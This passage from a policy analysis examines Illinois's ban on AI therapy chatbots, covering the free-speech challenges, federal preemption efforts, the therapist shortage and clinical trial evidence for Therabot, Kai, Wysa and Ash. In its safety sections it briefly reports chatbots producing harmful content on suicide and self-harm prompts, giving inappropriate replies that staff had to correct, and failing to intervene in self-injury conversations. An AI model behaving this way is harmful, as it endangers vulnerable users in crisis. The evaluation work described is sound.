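Illinois has good replies, however. Brokamp was a trained human licensed in another state, and no chatbot is comparable. The ruling covers only her situation, and a trial court in Washington cannot bind courts in Illinois. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in the Florida lawsuit over Character.AI declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage.

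The first successful challenge to the Act might come from a person, such as a life coach, rather than an AI company. Section 20(a) could cover a life coach who does nothing but talk. Colorado conceded in *Chiles* that life coaches could lawfully give the advice it forbade counselors to give. A life coach in Illinois would have a stronger free-speech claim than a chatbot company, and a court could rule for the coach without deciding anything about AI.

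The state would have its strongest case against a chatbot that claims to be human or licensed, because the First Amendment has long allowed laws against fraud. So the narrower law that Morgan tends to describe would be easier to defend than the one he wrote. He doesn't appear to have commented publicly on *Chiles* or *Brokamp*.

In *Federal Court Applies Chiles v. Salazar to Teletherapy Licensing Challenge*, NASW-Illinois called *Brokamp* narrow but warned that rules on professional qualifications may become more vulnerable if courts treat therapy mainly as speech. The association objected that clinical social work "is not simply conversation". It didn't mention the Act, but its concern also applies to a law built on licensing.

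Companies are already using *Chiles* to challenge other kinds of regulation. *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) described a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and another by the software company RealPage against New York's limits on rent-setting algorithms. By mid-July 2026, neither suit had produced a ruling on the free-speech argument, and Colorado had repealed the provisions that xAI challenged. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicted that the decision would reach well beyond conversion therapy.

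### Federal attempts to block state AI laws

Congress could override the Act even if the Act doesn't violate the First Amendment. In May 2025, House Republicans added a clause to a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models and systems for ten years. Morgan called the idea "unprecedented and dangerous" in a statement six days before the Illinois Senate passed his therapy bill (Miller, 2025, *Rep. Morgan calls congressional AI proposal 'as dumb as it is risky'*).

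Morgan accepted that federal law often overrides state law. He objected that Congress would be blocking state restrictions before passing any of its own, and said he couldn't think of another case where it had done that. He named health care among the areas where people should worry most. The U.S. Senate later removed the clause from the bill.

President Donald Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and the threat doesn't seem to have discouraged Illinois. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) listed it among the states that were pressing ahead with AI regulation six months later. In July 2026 Pritzker signed another AI law, modeled on bills in California and New York. He said that Congress and the president should pass similar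 legislation but had been unwilling to (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

Some critics of the Act would also prefer federal rules, but for different reasons than Trump's. Wright told Marketplace that national regulation would be more uniform and specific, and she can imagine well-tested mental health chatbots operating under it with human monitoring.

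A federal ban on state AI laws might not override the whole Act. Section 20(b) would be an obvious target because its four prohibitions all concern AI. But section 20(a) covers all unlicensed therapy, with or without AI. That breadth makes the Act hard for companies to follow, but it could also make it harder for Congress to override, because Illinois could argue that it was enforcing an ordinary licensing rule that happens to apply to software.

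## Does the ban take affordable help away from people who need it?

The ban cost about 1,500 people in Illinois a chatbot that at least some of them valued, by its maker's count, but nobody has shown that it left them worse off. The critics' argument has four steps:

1. Therapists in Illinois are scarce and expensive.
2. Some AI tools help people who are depressed, anxious or grieving.
3. The Act removes those tools from the state.
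4. People who lose them get no help or turn to something riskier.

The shortage is real, and trials published since the legislature voted have strengthened the case that some chatbots help people with milder symptoms. Little is known yet about what people do after losing access to a chatbot.

### How scarce therapists are

At the end of 2025, about 7 million people in Illinois, more than half the population, lived in federally designated mental health professional shortage areas, according to KFF's *Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)*. Those areas had 22.9% of the practitioners they needed, compared with 27.3% nationally. Illinois would have needed 301 more practitioners to end the shortage by the federal definition.

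That number looks small next to the more than 20,000 licensed social workers NASW-Illinois says it represents, because the federal definition is based mostly on psychiatrists. Becker's Behavioral Health says an area generally qualifies if it has at least 30,000 residents per psychiatrist, or 20,000 where need is unusually high. So the figures are better evidence of a shortage of psychiatrists than of counselors.

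The evidence on therapists in general is less precise. Public News Service (2025) reported in February that advocates estimated Cook County, which includes Chicago, needed 50% more mental health workers. Neil Parikh of Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, told The Center Square that people may have to drive two hours to a therapist their insurance may not cover. He gave no figures on cost. But Morgan's allies don't seem to dispute that there is a shortage, only that chatbots are the answer to it.

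### Ash's users in Illinois

Parikh said in June 2025 that the bill would cut off about 1,500 people. That is the company's own count, equal to roughly one in every 4,700 people living in the shortage areas, and it leaves out anyone who would have signed up later. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers advance new limits on mental health chatbots* (2025) cited a YouGov survey in which only 11% of respondents were open to using AI for mental health support, but if Illinois is typical, that is still about a million adults.

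Ash left Illinois, and by October 2025 the company was using a notice in the app to urge people there to email their legislators about "misguided legislation", Shastri reported. The company itself decided to leave, but it had little choice if it wanted to keep selling Ash as therapy.

Before the governor signed the bill, the Illinois radio station Cities 92.9 published an opinion piece by an Ash user whose mother had died of cancer the previous October. The user tried in-person therapy and support groups, but grief often came at other times, such as 2 a.m. or while making dinner. They wrote that Ash helped them calm down and feel less alone.

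The piece repeats the company's figure of 1,500 users and its main argument against the bill, so it isn't independent evidence for either. It is still a believable account of why someone would want such an app. But this person had found a therapist and lacked someone to talk to between sessions, which hiring more therapists wouldn't necessarily fix.

### Therabot, and what a waiting list can prove

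The best-known evidence that a chatbot can treat people comes from Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College trained on therapy dialogues written by the team. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes a trial of 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks, with daily prompts to use it, and let them keep it for another four. The other 104 went on a waiting list.

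Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with that diagnosis, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). All three groups improved significantly more than people who were waiting for access to the app. The percentages compare users' scores with their own earlier scores, so they include any improvement that would have happened without the app.

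Staff also monitored every interaction with the chatbot, stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, warned that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, nevertheless called the results comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy". The trial couldn't show that, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to a therapist. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, while the Therabot group got daily prompts, attention and a reason to expect improvement. Any of these can lower a score on a symptom questionnaire, whatever the chatbot says. Comparing Therabot's results with those of earlier therapy trials wouldn't show it either, because those trials had different patients. Researchers would have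 to assign similar people at random to Therabot or a therapist, and Heinz and colleagues called for a comparison with in-person therapy.

But the critics' argument doesn't require Therabot to be as good as a therapist. Almost three quarters of its users were getting no other treatment. A waiting list is a fair comparison for people who would otherwise be on one, and a chatbot could be much worse than a therapist and still be worth having.

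However, the Illinois ban did not take Therabot away from anyone. Therabot was still in beta testing in July 2026, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). By then Jacobson and Heinz had founded a company to bring it to the public, so they have a commercial interest in laws like this one.

### Trials with other comparisons

In a trial in Israel, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*). Students who used Kai did better than those in group therapy by about 2.2 points on a 21-point anxiety scale.

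Kai's lead over group therapy is less impressive than it sounds, because more than half of it came from anxiety rising in the therapy groups. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026), by the same team, gives average scores for 977 students. Anxiety fell from 7.2 to 6.3 with Kai but rose from 7.5 to 8.7 in group therapy, almost exactly as it did on the waiting list. The students' symptoms were mild on average, and licensed clinicians reviewed any conversation that the software flagged as risky.

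*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) tested an AI app on 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe distress. After six months, the women with access were better off by 0.3 standard deviations, a modest gain, and the study found no evidence of harm. They were also more likely to seek ordinary psychotherapy, which is evidence against the fear that an app keeps people away from therapists.

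The trial most relevant to the critics' argument also had the least encouraging results. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, researchers gave the chatbot Wysa to patients in London who were waiting for therapy. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. But only 76 patients took part and 30 dropped out, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit.

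### The evidence on Ash

The evidence for Ash is weaker than for Therabot or Kai. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang et al., 2025), a study by Slingshot and university researchers, followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety. After ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79. Those are large drops, but the study had no control group, and people often sign up for help when they feel especially bad, so many would have improved anyway. The researchers also classed 57% of the participants as "non-responding".

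Aguilar (2025), in *Therapy chatbot study lands with a thud*, reported that outside experts considered the study an important step but thought it proved nothing and that the safety tests were less comprehensive than Slingshot suggested. The researchers have since extended the follow-up to a year and added a safety benchmark, but still have no control group.

Later studies of Ash haven't fixed this. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), Van Swearingen, Hull and Sarma followed users for only four weeks and called their findings preliminary. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compared active users with people who had registered but weren't using the app. The active users reported better health and less use of acute care, but they may have been healthier or more motivated from the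 start.

The pilot also excluded people with psychosis, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts. Those are the people Morgan was most worried about, and the study can't show whether Ash is safe for them.

### Are the remaining chatbots riskier?

Ash's notice, an Ash user's opinion piece and several policy groups all complain that Illinois banned tools built for mental health but not general chatbots. That is largely true, since the Act probably doesn't cover ChatGPT in its ordinary form. But most of the evidence that the banned tools are safer than general chatbots comes from Ash.

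*Beyond Simulations* (2026) tested Ash and six general models with prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Ash produced potentially harmful content 6.2% of the time, compared with 18% to 52% for the general models. The study also audited 20,000 real Ash conversations. Its clinicians found no conversation about suicide risk in which Ash failed to offer crisis resources, but they found three about non-suicidal self-injury in which it did not intervene.

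Hull and colleagues also tested Ash with the method from *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), in which an AI plays vulnerable users for up to ten turns of conversation. Ash had a risk score of 1.39, while nine general models had a median score of 4.48. A second AI judge gave both higher scores but ranked them in the same order.

These large differences favor the critics. But Slingshot's researchers helped run the second comparison, and general models change so quickly that the gap may already be different. The results also apply only to Ash. Anyone can sell a general chatbot under a therapist's name. The Act would ban that product too, and the case for banning it is much stronger.

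General chatbots may also help about as much as therapy chatbots. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, to ChatGPT or to no treatment. After three weeks, both chatbot groups scored lower than the untreated group on one of two depression measures, by nearly the same amount. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being. The trial was too small to detect a modest difference between the chatbots, and it excluded people in psychiatric treatment. But if the result holds up, someone who loses a therapy app and switches to ChatGPT may lose little of the benefit but face more risk in a crisis.

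Many people were using general chatbots for help with their mental health regardless of the Act. One in five American teenagers and young adults turns to chatbots for something like mental health support, according to a survey cited by Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, in *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait*.

### No way to prove that a tool is safe

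Jacobson objects mainly to the ban's effect on future apps. He told Shastri that Illinois had no clear pathway for a developer to show that an app is safe and effective. He saw little sense in sticking with the status quo because "the traditional system right now is really failing folks". But he also said in the same interview that the field was moving too fast.

He is right that the Act makes no exception for a chatbot that succeeds in a large trial or wins federal approval, so even a proven AI therapist would be illegal in Illinois. Gaps in federal oversight are part of the problem, though. Sara Gerke pointed out to IGPA that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't review many of these products because companies market them as "wellness" tools, and that there is still no clear way to check generative AI for safety or effectiveness. To write such an exception, Illinois would have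 had to invent a test or wait for the federal government to create one.

The Act may also make it harder to gather the evidence. R Street Institute's *Mental Health Professionals Should Oversee AI, Not Face Sanctions for Doing So* argues that a licensed professional in Illinois can't legally oversee a study in which people with mental health needs use a therapeutic chatbot, even to find and fix dangerous advice. A researcher could argue that study participants aren't "clients", but few psychologists would want to risk their license on that reading. The think tank is less convincing when it claims that the Act lets a life coach lead a client through a chatbot session, because life coaching isn't among the Act's exceptions.

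Critics usually cite Utah's disclosure law as the better model. It lets companies offer mental health chatbots if they, among other things, tell users that the chatbot isn't human. Pluribus News reported that Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors new technology, called the Illinois law a "near lockout" and praised Utah for allowing experiments that might improve access.

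Utah's approach would have kept Ash available, but it doesn't really answer Jacobson, because rules on disclosure and privacy don't require a company to prove that its chatbot works. Telling suicidal users that they are talking to software also does little for them if the software gives bad advice. Whyte proposes requiring FDA review for any chatbot that diagnoses or treats people, which is stricter than Utah's law but looser than a ban. FDA review would give developers the route Jacobson wants, but it depends on the federal government.

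### Hillman's reply

Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the bill on behalf of NASW-Illinois, has answered the access argument more directly than anyone else on Morgan's side. He told The Center Square that filling the gap with unaccountable bots is "a gamble with people's lives". He said AI has no ethics and doesn't escalate when someone is in crisis. When it gets something wrong, "there's no malpractice insurance or license to suspend". Parikh had complained that the bill contained no guardrails for designing safe systems. Hillman replied that the bill drew the line between areas open to technological innovation and areas where the public needs protection.

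His point about crises is too sweeping. Therabot offered users a button to call 911 or a crisis line, and in the Ash pilot, clinicians confirmed that the app responded correctly in all 76 sessions its software flagged. His criticism fits Earkick better, since its chief executive said the app was never designed to prevent suicide.

Hillman also told Shastri that "not everybody who's feeling sad needs a therapist". But he called it "such a privileged position" to tell people with serious problems or suicidal thoughts, "I know that there's a workforce shortage but here's a bot". He fears that people with money will see a therapist while everyone else gets software.

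This is a good argument about people who are seriously ill, and the trials provide little evidence against it, but it is weaker for everyone else. If many sad people don't need a therapist, a chatbot might suit them, but the Act bans it for them too. The ban also doesn't make it easier for poorer people to see a therapist. Supporters of the law told Shastri they were open to changing it.

### Morgan's reply

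Morgan has said much less about access. When the bill passed, he said in NASW-IL's announcement that the behavioral health system "cannot afford to be replaced by unqualified chatbots with no malpractice liability". He added that clear rules on AI would let providers "continue delivering critical access to care". After the signing, he said in the IDFPR announcement that the law protected residents from unregulated bots "while ensuring access to qualified mental health professionals".

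The Act doesn't ensure that access. It keeps unqualified providers out, but it doesn't pay for new therapists or require insurers to cover more therapy. His point about liability is stronger, because a patient harmed by a therapist can sue for malpractice and complain to the Department. People can sue chatbot makers too, but they can't ask the state to take away a chatbot's license. Still, lawmakers could have addressed this without a ban by requiring companies to carry insurance and accept liability.

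Morgan doesn't appear to have said publicly what people who can't find a therapist should do. He talked to Marketplace about dangerous advice. The published summary of his radio interview on The 21st Show, *State lawmakers on the push to ban AI therapy in Illinois*, mentions the dangers of AI but not the shortage of therapists.

### Protecting jobs

Rinehart argues that the law is partly economic protectionism, citing the line in the state's press release about protecting jobs. He attributes the line to Governor Pritzker, but the Department issued the release and the line isn't a quotation from the governor. Morgan made a similar argument in the House, so the charge doesn't depend on that line alone.

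So protecting jobs was clearly one of the aims. That doesn't make the safety concerns false, and every licensing law protects the people who already have licenses. But the aim of protecting jobs is hard to reconcile with the therapist shortage. If therapists have more patients than they can see, a chatbot that serves the rest threatens few jobs.

The best defense of the ban is that insurers and clinics might use cheap chatbots as an excuse to stop paying for therapists, leaving patients with less human care. Morgan may have meant this when he spoke of the system being "replaced". The Mexican trial suggests that individual users don't abandon therapy for an app, but we can't predict from it what insurers would do.

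### Nobody has measured the effect

No published study appears to have measured whether the Act changed how many people in Illinois get help. Researchers could compare Illinois with neighboring states without a ban, such as Wisconsin and Indiana, before and after August 2025. Such comparisons will become easier as more states pass bans at different times.

Slingshot could get useful evidence much sooner by asking its former Illinois users whether they found a therapist, switched to ChatGPT or went without help. It doesn't appear to have published such a survey.
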